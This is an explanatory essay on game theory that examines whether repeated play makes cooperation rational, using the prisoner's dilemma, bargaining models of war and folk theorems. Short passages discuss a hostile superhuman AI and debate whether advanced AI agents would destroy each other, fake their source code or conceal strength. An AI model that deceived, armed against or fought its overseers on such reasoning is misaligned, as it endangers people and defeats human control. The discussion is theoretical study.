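# Does Repeated Conflict Make Cooperation Rational for Agents with Divergent Goals?

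## The argument and the ideas it relies on

Conflict between agents with different goals is a standard subject of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An agent is anything that pursues goals, such as a person, a firm, a state or an AI system. One long-running question is whether such agents have a reason to cooperate when they share no values and no authority keeps order among them. A common answer is that the parties will face each other again and none will stay dominant forever, so each does better over time by cooperating than by taking what it can today. Political scientists and economists have used versions of this answer to think about trade, arms races and war. Writers on artificial intelligence have also used it, because future AI systems may have goals that differ from those of the people who build them.

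No standard text sets out the whole argument. The version below is reconstructed from writers who each defend only part of it.

1. Agents with divergent goals meet in conflict repeatedly.
2. No winner keeps its gains, because it eventually loses.
3. Repeated play makes cooperation pay.
4. The agents in question meet the conditions of the result in premise 3.
5. So cooperation is their rational strategy.

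Premises 1 and 3 both draw on *War and Peace* (Aumann, 2005), the Nobel lecture in economics by the game theorist Robert Aumann. He treated war as a single continuing phenomenon, as old as civilization, and summarized what game theory has to offer on it as "Repetition Enables Cooperation." This slogan is based on the folk theorem, the result that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in a game they play repeatedly.

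Premise 2 is harder to find in print. The closest statement is an online forum post, *It's a 'superrational' extension of the proven optimality of cooperation*, which argues that in an open world any agent, however strong, risks meeting a stronger one. Such an agent should therefore treat weaker agents as it would want stronger ones to treat it. Premise 2 is a stronger claim because it makes the eventual loss certain, while the post treats such a meeting only as a risk or, at most, as likely.

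Writers seldom state premise 4, although the argument needs it because a theorem applies only to agents that satisfy its assumptions. The forum post extends its conclusion to long-term rational agents "at all scale", from humans to AI systems far more capable than humans. Aumann was more guarded about his own result, adding the condition that the players must not care too much about the present compared with the future.

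### Games, payoffs and the prisoner's dilemma

A game is any situation in which two or more players each make a choice and the outcome depends on all their choices. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for one player, by that player's own standards. Payoffs need not be monetary or selfish. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984), a political scientist's study of how self-interested parties come to cooperate without a central authority, gives the example of a sister whose payoffs already include her concern for her brother. The two can still come into conflict.

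A strategy is a plan for what a player will do in every situation that might arise. In a single round, it is just one move. In a long game, it is a rule such as "cooperate first, and afterwards copy whatever the other player did last".

Most of this literature uses the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher are usually credited with discovering the game. They worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story, in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences.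 Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

This report uses the payoffs Axelrod assigned to the four outcomes. One player, Row, chooses a row of the table, and the other, Column, chooses a column at the same time. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

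Suppose the two play once. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row therefore does better by defecting, whatever Column does. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Talking beforehand does not change this result if promises can't be enforced, since each player still gains by breaking a promise to cooperate. Aumann points out that enforceable contracts would solve the problem. If a court would punish a defector, the two players could sign an agreement to cooperate and collect 3 points each. The argument from repetition is meant for agents who have no such court.

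Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of the single round. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. We can find the equilibria by checking each cell of the table. If both players cooperate, either can raise its score from 3 points to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise its score from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch.

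The exact numbers matter less than their order. Any game with two such moves is a prisoner's dilemma if each player ranks defecting alone first, mutual cooperation second, mutual defection third, and cooperating alone last. Axelrod also requires mutual cooperation to earn each player more points than taking turns exploiting each other, a condition that becomes relevant once the game repeats. The payoffs in the table meet this condition, since a player who alternates between 5 and 0 averages only 2.5 points a round.

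Few real cases have numerical payoffs, but many have the same structure. Axelrod's example is two industrial countries with barriers against each other's exports. Both would gain if both removed their barriers, but each is better off keeping its own whatever the other does.

### Divergent goals and strictly opposed goals

A zero-sum game is one in which whatever one side gains the other loses, in every outcome. Chess is the usual example. If a win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0, the two players' scores always add up to 1, and no result is better for both than some other result. (Subtracting half a point from every score brings the total to exactly zero and changes nothing else.)

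The prisoner's dilemma does not have this property, because the payoffs add up to 6 when both players cooperate, 5 when one exploits the other, and 2 when both defect. Row and Column have divergent goals, since each would most like to be the lone defector, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Goals are divergent when the players rank at least some outcomes differently, and strictly opposed only when every improvement for one player is a loss for the other. Premise 1 refers only to divergent goals.

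How a player should reason depends on which of these situations it is in. Axelrod observes that a chess master can safely plan for the move he fears most, because an opponent with opposed interests will look for that move. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who always expects the worst will expect defection and defect in turn, and both players may then be stuck with 1 point a round.

This contrast is largely why people who write about AI are interested in the argument. They have long used chess to illustrate a contest with a superior machine. In a March 2023 TIME article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, compared humanity facing a hostile superhuman intelligence to a 10-year-old playing against Stockfish 15, a very strong chess program.

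A commenter on the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objected to comparisons of this type, arguing that people concerned with AI safety often rely on analogies with chess and Go, where the smartest and most ruthless player wins, but that most real interactions are more like repeated games that are not zero-sum. The post asked whether the smarter animal generally wins, and noted that chimpanzees live alongside leopards without dominating them and quite often die in encounters with them.

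The commenter offered two examples. The first is the Hawk-Dove game of the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price, in which animals competing for food or mates can either fight or give way. With certain payoffs, aggressive and peaceful strategies coexist stably in a population, which may be why a stag often yields to a rival without a fight. The second is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who visibly commits to going straight can beat a more intelligent opponent, whose best remaining choice is to swerve.

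Iyad Rahwan, then a professor at MIT, told MIT Technology Review (*AI Can Beat Us at Poker*) that most human interaction is not zero-sum, and that AI researchers had overlooked this while measuring progress by victories in competitive games.

The commenter claimed both that real interactions are repeated and that they are not zero-sum, but either can be true without the other. A match of twenty chess games is repeated but still zero-sum, while a prisoner's dilemma between strangers who never meet again is non-zero-sum but not repeated. Besides chess, Yudkowsky also used the comparison of the 11th century fighting the 21st, which is about the difference in military technology. An army with swords could lose to an army with aircraft even if both would have preferred a settlement.

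### Repetition and the discount factor

Game theorists call a single round of a repeated game the stage game. Eric Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes the standard case, in which the rules stay the same each round but the history of play grows. Players can respond to that history, so defecting in one round can leave a player worse off in later rounds.

Axelrod also assumes that each player can recognise the other and remember their past dealings. Neither can make binding threats or promises, change the other's payoffs, eliminate the other, or leave the interaction. Other versions of the repeated game relax some of these assumptions, but his list gives an idea of what premise 4 requires of real agents.

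The discount factor, written δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. Axelrod gives two reasons why future rounds usually count for less. Players tend to value a payoff less the longer they must wait for it, and there is always some chance that they will not meet again, because one of them moves away, dies or goes bankrupt.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 1 point in every round is worth 1 now, 0.9 for the next round, 0.81 for the one after, and so on without end. The sum of such a series is

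1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1 / (1 − δ),

which is 10 when δ is 0.9. Endless mutual defection is therefore worth 10 points and endless mutual cooperation, at 3 points a round, is worth 30.

The 0.9 can also represent the chance that the game continues. Suppose that Row values a point next year as much as a point today, but that after every round there is a 10% chance that play stops for good. The chance of reaching the second round is then 0.9, the third 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the fourth 0.729. Multiplying each round's 3 points by the chance of reaching that round gives the same series as above, so Row's expected total is again 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, pointed out this equivalence in his comments on Flood and Dresher's work. Such a game lasts ten rounds on average, although fewer than half reach an eighth round.

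When a player discounts future rounds for both reasons, the two weights multiply to give the discount factor δ. A very patient player who values the next round at 0.99 of this one, but sees a 9% chance that play will stop, has a δ of 0.99 × 0.91, or about 0.9. Patience alone does not guarantee a high δ. The calculation holds only if play ends by chance and neither side earns anything afterwards. It does not cover a player who ends the contest by destroying the other and continues to collect payoffs.

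### Three readings of "rational"

The conclusion of the argument calls cooperation rational, and writers on repeated games use that word, or near equivalents, in at least three senses.

The most demanding definition of a rational strategy is one that is best whatever the others do. Defection meets this definition in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod gives a short proof that no strategy meets it in the repeated game once δ is high enough, because the best strategy then depends on the opponent's. Always defecting is the best reply to an opponent who always defects, but never defecting is the best reply to grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the opponent first defects and then defects forever. With δ at 0.9, steady cooperation against grim trigger earns 30 points, while constant defection earns 14 (5 in the first round and the equivalent of 9 from all later rounds).

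A more permissive reading counts a strategy as rational if it is part of some equilibrium, meaning it is a best reply to strategies that are themselves best replies. This is close to Aumann's usage. He defines behaviour as rational if it serves a person's interests given what that person knows, and he describes an equilibrium as a situation in which everyone's plans are rational in this sense when they know each other's plans. The standard is easy to meet. Even two players who defect in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma are in equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone. Aumann insisted that war can be rational and thought it a serious mistake to dismiss it as irrational.

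The word can also mean that reasoning agents are likely to choose the strategy. A strategy that is part of an equilibrium is not necessarily one they are likely to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each get 4 if they hunt stag together, a hunter who hunts hare gets 3 regardless, and a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0. Hunting stag together and both hunting hare are both equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first. But a hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and treats the two possibilities as equally likely, expects 2 points from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. Game theorists call hunting hare risk-dominant, and a cautious player may well choose it.

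People may also fail to play any equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, each player does better by defecting in that round because it cannot affect any later ones. Cooperating in the round before cannot change what happens in the last, so defecting is better there too, and so on back to the first round. But Flood and Dresher's two colleagues did not defect in every one of their hundred rounds. Nash's explanation was that human players cannot be expected to reason backwards through so long a game.

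Supporters of the argument interpret it in different ways. By "enables", Aumann means that cooperation can be an equilibrium. Axelrod asks about likely behaviour, namely the conditions under which cooperation will emerge. His players need not be rational. They may act from habit or imitation, and he applies the framework even to bacteria. *It's a 'superrational' extension of the proven optimality of cooperation* presents cooperation as though game theory had shown it to be simply the best policy, but its author concedes in the discussion below the post that cooperation is not optimal under some conditions.

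## Why repetition cannot create cooperation in a strictly zero-sum conflict

Repetition gives two players no reason to cooperate if their game is strictly zero-sum. Premise 1 refers only to divergent goals, but people often describe wars and rivalries as zero-sum. If that description were literally true, the argument would fail at the start.

### The value of a zero-sum game

Matching pennies is one of the simplest zero-sum games. Two players, Row and Column, each lay down a coin at the same time. Row wins a point from Column if the coins match, and Column wins a point from Row if they differ.

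| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row plays tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A predictable player loses this game. If Row plays heads 60% of the time and Column knows it, Column can play tails every round and win an average of 0.2 points a round. Row can prevent this by tossing the coin instead of choosing a side. The toss matches Column's coin half the time, so Row expects 0 points whatever Column does. Column can also toss its coin, so that Row cannot expect more than 0.

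Game theorists call this number the value of the game, v. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves has such a value, a result known as the minimax theorem. Row has a strategy, possibly a random one like the coin toss, that guarantees it at least v on average, and Column has a strategy that holds Row's average to at most v. The lecture slides *Repeated Games* state the theorem as the equality of two solutions. In one, each player maximizes the payoff it can guarantee itself, and in the other, each player keeps the other's payoff as low as possible.

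Now suppose that the players repeat a zero-sum game without end and share the same discount factor δ.

1. Row can use its guaranteeing strategy afresh in every round and ignore the history of play. It then expects at least v a round, or v / (1 − δ) in total, whatever Column does.
2. Column can do the same, so it expects at least −v a round, or −v / (1 − δ) in total.
3. In equilibrium neither player can gain by changing its own strategy, so each must get at least its guaranteed total. But the two totals add up to zero, so neither player can get more than its guarantee unless the other gets less. Row therefore gets exactly v / (1 − δ), and Column gets exactly the opposite.

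The same reasoning holds from any later round the players reach, so each round is worth v on average. This is true however patient the players are, because the proof works for every δ below 1.

Even an agreement to take turns winning would break down. Suppose Row and Column agree to alternate wins at matching pennies, starting with Row. With δ at 0.9, Column's total is −1 + 0.9 − 0.81 + …, or about −0.53. Column does better by tossing its coin every round, which gives it an expected total of 0. Row can't deter this by threatening to abandon the agreement for good, because the worst it can then do is hold Column to an expected total of 0, which Column prefers to the agreement.

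The threat of ending cooperation fails in a two-player zero-sum game because of the players' minmax payoffs. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Equilibria of Infinitely Repeated Games*, define a player's minmax payoff as the most it can get when the others choose the strategies that limit it most. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1 point, since a player facing constant defection can always defect too. Mutual cooperation pays each player 3 points, so each has 2 points a round to lose if cooperation ends. In a two-player zero-sum game, the minmax payoffs already add up to everything the players can have between them, so nothing is left to reward cooperation.

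The result no longer holds with three players. If three people divide a fixed sum by majority vote, any two of them can share it and leave the third with nothing. Those two have a reason to cooperate even though the total never changes.

### Costly conflict and the bargaining range

War is usually not zero-sum. It destroys lives and property, so the two sides' payoffs add up to less if they fight than if they settle, unless they enjoy fighting for its own sake. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that this cost is the central puzzle about war, because both sides know beforehand that fighting will be costly and so have a reason to look for the same settlement without it.

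A few numbers in his model illustrate the point. Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory they could divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes everything. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7, and war would cause losses worth 0.1 to A and 0.15 to B.

- A expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, so it prefers any peaceful share above 0.6.
- B expects 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 from war, so it prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 0.15, which means any share for A below 0.85.

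Both sides therefore prefer every division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.85 to a war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. In general it runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, where p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs. Its width here is 0.25, the amount war would destroy.

A and B still have opposed interests within the range of settlements that both prefer to war. If A's share rises from 0.65 to 0.75, B's share falls by 0.10. The range also shifts with the balance of power, so a settlement within it may be very unequal. If A had a 99% chance of winning a war and expected losses from fighting equal to 0.01 of the prize, it would insist on at least 0.98 of the prize.

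Risk aversion widens the range of shares that both sides prefer to war. Fearon assumes that each side is either risk-neutral or risk-averse, meaning that it likes a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Suppose both sides value a share at its square root, so that half the prize is worth about 0.71 to each. A now prefers any share above 0.36 to war, because it values a share of 0.36 at 0.6, the same as war. B accepts any share for A up to about 0.98. Even without the costs of war, both would prefer a share for A between 0.49 and 0.91 to fighting.

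A fixed prize does not by itself make a game zero-sum. Two risk-averse people forced to play matching pennies for their life savings would both prefer not to play.

### Why rational parties still fight

Since a bargaining range almost always exists, Fearon asks what stops rational parties from settling within it. He gives most weight to two explanations. The first is that a party has private information and a reason to misrepresent it.

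Each side may know things about its own strength that the other does not. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A wants more than 0.6 of the prize and B wants more than 0.45, so no division satisfies both. Fearon does not think this disagreement explains war on its own, because rational parties should realise that only one probability can be correct and could find it by pooling what they know. They may refuse to do so because a party that looks stronger gets better terms, and because revealing a war plan can ruin it.

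He illustrates this with the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Japan could not convince Russia of this by announcing it, since the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

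War can also follow when the sides agree about their relative strength but one does not know how much the other minds fighting. In a version of Fearon's model, A makes a single demand and B either gives way or fights. If A knew that B's cost of war was 0.15, it would demand 0.85 and B would accept. But suppose A knows only that B's cost is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25. Demanding 0.75 is safe, because B gives way in either case. Demanding 0.95 leads to war half the time, but A still does better on average, earning 0.775 (half of 0.95 plus half of the 0.6 it expects from war).

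A could ask B what war would cost it, but B would give the lower figure whichever was true. Fearon proves that, in any equilibrium in which A does not randomise its demands, announcements that cost nothing to make do not change what A demands. German leaders reasoned much like this in July 1914, when Russia warned that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had dismissed such warnings in advance as "blustering". A costly step, such as mobilising troops, is more convincing, but it can also make war more likely.

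Repetition can help with this problem because, as Fearon notes, announcements may become believable if the parties expect enough similar disputes to make a reputation worth keeping. But expecting more disputes can also lead parties to fight, which is the opposite of what the argument from repetition predicts. A leader who expects further challenges may fight a damaging war now to avoid looking weak later. Fearon cites Finland and the Chechens as small parties that fought losing wars against larger ones to show that they were hard to subjugate.

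Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, doubts that private information explains long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually have a good idea of each other's strength and resolve. He also points out that Britain moved towards war in 1939 as it grew more certain about Hitler's aims, because it was unwilling to satisfy them. Opponents who learn more about each other through repeated conflict can therefore discover that no settlement is acceptable to both.

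Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem. For instance, a party that expects to grow stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's terms. He gives less weight to indivisible prizes, such as a throne that two princes both want, because the parties can usually trade other things, pay compensation or draw lots. He mentions Mafia families that avoided costly wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

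Powell goes further and treats indivisibility as a commitment problem. If A and B cannot split the prize, they can hold a lottery that gives A a 0.7 chance of winning it and B a 0.3 chance, the same chances they would have in a war, but without the damage of fighting. Even parties that like to gamble would prefer this lottery to war. But the loser could still fight instead of accepting the result, which creates the commitment problem.

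These explanations do not predict which disputes will end in war. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that whether a particular dispute leads to war depends partly on chance.

### Whether superintelligent agents would always settle

People interested in advanced AI have argued over how far this analysis applies to agents much more capable than humans. One participant in an online discussion claimed that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war. The participant reasoned that neither agent can prove what it wants, because it could fake even its own source code, so each is safer destroying the other.

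Another participant replied that war wastes resources. Sufficiently rational agents would agree on how a war would turn out and divide the resources accordingly, without fighting. They might even build a joint successor that pursued a mix of their goals, weighted by how each agent would have fared in the war.

A third participant answered with Fearon's two explanations. Even highly intelligent agents may be unable to make binding commitments, and agents that might have to fight have reason to keep secrets and exaggerate their strength. The defender of settlement proposed that if A has a hidden advantage, B could first bind itself to give A a larger share if an inspection confirms it. Others objected that A weakens its advantage by revealing that it has one, and that the advantage might be a way of cheating on such commitments. An agent that expected a larger share for being more dangerous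 would also have a reason to arm before bargaining began.

The defender conceded that bargaining between such agents is very hard and that almost nobody knows how it would go. He also counted the ability to make binding commitments as part of being "sufficiently rational". That definition makes his claim much easier to defend, but the claim no longer follows from intelligence alone. One critic compared his claim to saying that rational players never defect in a prisoner's dilemma if they can talk to each other, which is false when they cannot enforce their promises.

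### Parties that care about their lead

The bargaining range depends on each side wanting more for itself. If each wants only to be ahead of the other, the range disappears. In the same war between A and B, A expects 0.6 and B expects 0.15, so A's expected lead is 0.45. A peaceful division gives A the same lead if A gets 0.725 and B gets 0.275. A would rather fight than accept less, and B would rather fight than give A more. At exactly 0.725, neither cares whether they fight. The losses from war no longer give both sides a reason to avoid it, because a loss to one side improves the other's relative position.

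A prisoner's dilemma changes in the same way. If Row and Column count only the difference between their scores, Axelrod's payoffs become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 0, 0 | −5, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, −5 | 0, 0 |

Mutual cooperation is now worth no more than mutual defection. The game is zero-sum with a value of 0, and the proof above applies however often the players meet.

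Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how far states think like this. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) defended the realist school, which stresses that no authority stands above states to protect them. He argued that writers more hopeful about cooperation had misunderstood how this affects states. In his view, a state fears that its partner will gain more from a deal than it does, because the partner may later become an enemy. The state may therefore refuse a deal that would make it better off.

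Grieco expressed this in a formula. A state's payoff is its own gain minus k times the amount by which its partner's gain exceeds its own, where k measures how much the state minds falling behind. If a state gains 25 from a deal, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, used this example to show that the formula supports a less pessimistic conclusion than Grieco's, because the state would accept a deal that gives its partner more than twice as much. He also objected that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. A state that a third party would otherwise destroy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more.

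The formula also covers players who care only partly about relative gains. If A and B both have a k of 1, the bargaining range in the war example shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.08. The range keeps narrowing as k rises but never closes. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ at 0.9, cooperating with a player who uses grim trigger still earns 30 points, because both players score the same. Defecting earns 14 points plus 5k, because the defector also values the 5-point lead from the first round. Cooperation therefore remains the better reply until k passes 3.2. Players who care somewhat about their lead can still cooperate, but they have to be more patient.

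In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal reached a similar conclusion about the number of players. Concern with relative gains hinders cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. If A gains 2 from a deal and B gains 3, A falls 1 point behind B but moves 2 points ahead of every state outside the deal. By contrast, *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) models decisions to fight in small groups, such as neighbouring countries, and finds that evolutionarily stable preferences in these groups lead players to reject some peaceful divisions that they would accept in an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

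Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, questioned whether states need to care about relative gains for their own sake. In his model, states care only about what they end up with themselves, and whether they worry about relative gains depends on how easily they can use force. When an attack takes few resources, a state that gains more from trade today can use its lead to conquer its partner tomorrow, so the partner has reason to refuse the deal even though it does not mind being behind in itself. When an attack would take too many resources to be worthwhile, the lead is no threat and both can take the gains. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said that it left out other reasons for states to mind falling behind, and he accused Snidal of assuming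 the realist problem away.

The difference matters when an agent's goals are unknown. If an agent wants only to be ahead of its rival, no change in its circumstances will give the two a joint gain. If it fears what its rival could do with a lead, anything that increases an attacker's losses also makes cooperation easier. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a post by a political scientist, recommends Powell's article for showing how unclear the debate's terms are. It adds that any division of a good is relative. When India accepts the existing border with China, China keeps what it holds and India gets less than it wants, even if goodwill follows.

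The argument from repetition can therefore apply only if "zero-sum conflict" means just that the parties want the same limited prize. Fighting over it must cause them some loss, or at least expose them to a risk they would rather avoid, and each must care about its own share as well as its lead. A and B would save 0.25 by settling even if they met only once, so the gain does not come from repetition. Repeated meetings might, however, give them a reason to keep to the settlement when no court will enforce it.

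## How repeated play makes cooperation an equilibrium

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player that defects in one round can lose its partner's cooperation in every later round. If that loss outweighs the gain from defecting, two self-interested players can keep cooperating without a court to enforce their agreement. Whether the loss is large enough depends on the payoffs and the discount factor δ.

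### The grim-trigger condition

Suppose Column plays grim trigger. If Row always cooperates, it gets 3 points a round, or 3 / (1 − δ) in total. If Row defects now, it gets 5 points in this round and faces defection ever after. Its best reply from then on is to defect too, for 1 point a round, so its total is 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which is true when δ is at least 0.5. Row gains nothing by planning to defect later instead, since it faces the same choice in every round until somebody defects. Column is in the same position, so it is an equilibrium for both players to use grim trigger whenever δ is at least 0.5. Below 0.5, no other strategy can sustain mutual cooperation in every round, because a player can always get at least 1 point a round by defecting, and so no punishment can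 be harsher than grim trigger's.

Game theorists write T for the temptation payoff of a lone defector (5 here), R for the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment payoff of mutual defection (1) and S for the "sucker's" payoff of a lone cooperator (0). With these letters the condition becomes

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

If mutual defection gave each player 2 points instead of 1, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.67, because the punishment would be milder. S, the payoff for cooperating alone, does not appear in the formula because a player who is sure that its partner will cooperate does not need to consider it.

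Each player has to meet the condition with its own payoffs and discount factor, so one player's patience cannot make up for the other's impatience. Suppose Row is so much stronger than Column that it still gets 2.8 points a round from mutual defection. Row then needs a δ of at least 0.91, while Column still needs only 0.5.

Linking several games can help sustain cooperation when the players' positions differ. Conitzer's lecture slides, *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, give the example of two people who sit on two committees. Repetition may fail to sustain cooperation on either committee alone, yet succeed across both if each person chairs one. Each person then weighs the combined gains from defecting against the combined losses. The method fails if the same person chairs both.

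### What the folk theorem guarantees

Cooperation through grim trigger is one case of the folk theorem, which got its name because game theorists knew the result in the 1950s before anyone had published it. The theorem describes which average payoffs players can sustain. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by combining outcomes of the stage game, by switching between outcomes over time or by following a random signal that they all see. For example, Row and Column can average about 2.5 points each by taking turns as the lone defector.

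*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) begins with the classical version of the theorem. For any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minmax payoff, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those average payoffs, provided the players discount the future little enough. In the proof, the players follow a plan that produces these payoffs, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to its minmax payoff forever. A departure brings only a one-time gain, which for a patient enough player is smaller than the loss from the punishment.

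A Nash equilibrium can, however, include threats that nobody would want to carry out. Later versions of the theorem therefore use subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium after every history of play, including those in which someone has broken the plan.

- James Friedman proved in 1971 that patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does. They punish a defector by playing that equilibrium forever.
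- Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, proved that players who do not discount the future at all can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minmax level.
- Fudenberg and Maskin extended this to players who do discount the future. For any such payoffs in a two-player game, there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every δ above it, a subgame-perfect equilibrium has exactly those average payoffs. With three or more players, their proof needs an extra condition.

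In the prisoner's dilemma, Friedman's result already covers every payoff above the minmax level, because mutual defection gives each player exactly its minmax payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, no payoffs give both players more than their minmax levels, so there are none for the theorem to cover.

### Punishments that players would carry out

Grim trigger is a credible threat in the prisoner's dilemma because neither player gains by cooperating alone once both have started to defect. In other games, punishing someone lowers the punisher's own payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin illustrate this with a game that has the following payoffs (A and B are the two moves).

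| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| Row plays B | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Column can hold Row to its minmax payoff of 0 by playing B, but Column then gets −2 a round as long as Row replies with A. Column will do this only if it faces a worse punishment for refusing, and whoever imposes that punishment must also face one for refusing. Players who do not discount the future can make each punishment in this series longer than the last. With discounting, lengthening the punishments eventually stops working because rounds in the far future count for too little.

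In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, both punish at once. After any departure from the plan, both play B for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the plan. If either player departs during the punishment, it starts again. Each accepts the punishment because it is the only way back to better payoffs.

The same game also has bad equilibria. Move A is best for each player whatever the other does, so in a single round both play A and get 1 point, the best result for both. But suppose they repeat the game and use a shared signal to coordinate on playing A in 60% of rounds and B in the rest, which averages 0.2 points. A player that plays A when it is supposed to play B gains 1 point. If one round of joint punishment follows, it loses 1.2 points in that round, so it has no reason to deviate when δ is at least 0.83. Repetition can therefore keep two patient players at an outcome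 worse for both than the one they would reach in a single round.

With three or more players, punishers may get the same payoff as the player they punish. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which three players each choose one of two options, and all get 1 point if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but they also get 0, and any reward for punishing would go equally to the offender. Each player's minmax payoff is 0, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below 0.25.

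For three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin also require that payoffs can vary independently, which rules out such games and allows punishers to receive a small bonus later. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) uses a weaker condition from later work, under which the full theorem holds if no two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning payoffs that always rise and fall in proportion. Agents with divergent goals satisfy this condition because they rank at least some outcomes differently.

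Players might also agree to forget a defection, because once grim trigger has started, each earns 2 points a round less than they would by cooperating. The threat of punishment does little to deter a player who expects such an agreement. In *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1993) studied equilibria that are immune to this problem. They found that as the game gets longer, the set of payoffs in these equilibria approaches either a single point or a connected set of efficient outcomes, meaning outcomes in which no player can gain unless another loses.

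In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can avoid the problem by using a punishment that benefits the injured player. Suppose a defector must cooperate for one round while the other player defects, after which both cooperate again. The injured player gets 5 points in that round, so it has no reason to waive the punishment. The defector gets 5 points and then 0, instead of 3 in each round, so the punishment deters defection when δ is at least 0.67.

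### A known last round

Backward induction rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, but the argument also depends on the stage game having only one equilibrium, so that nothing the players do earlier can affect the last round. In *Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved a folk theorem for long games with a fixed end under weak conditions. It applies, for instance, when every player gets different payoffs in different equilibria of the stage game.

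Suppose that Row and Column can also fight. A player who fights gets −2 points, and a player who doesn't fight back when attacked gets −3. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but so is mutual fighting. If the players meet exactly twice, they can cooperate in the first round, then defect in the second if both cooperated and fight if either did not. Betrayal gains 2 points in the first round but loses 3 in the second, so first-round cooperation holds when δ is at least 0.67. Smith (1995) showed in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* that cooperation can be possible even if only one player starts with two different equilibrium payoffs, as long as that player's incentives can then help to discipline the others one at a time.

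An unlimited horizon is not sufficient for cooperation either. Benoît and Krishna (1998) give an example in which the game can go on forever but the chance of another round falls over time towards one half. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives 0, and cooperating alone gives −3. Cooperation is possible if a lone defector gets 4 points, but if it gets 5, the only equilibrium is constant defection, even when δ starts very close to 1.

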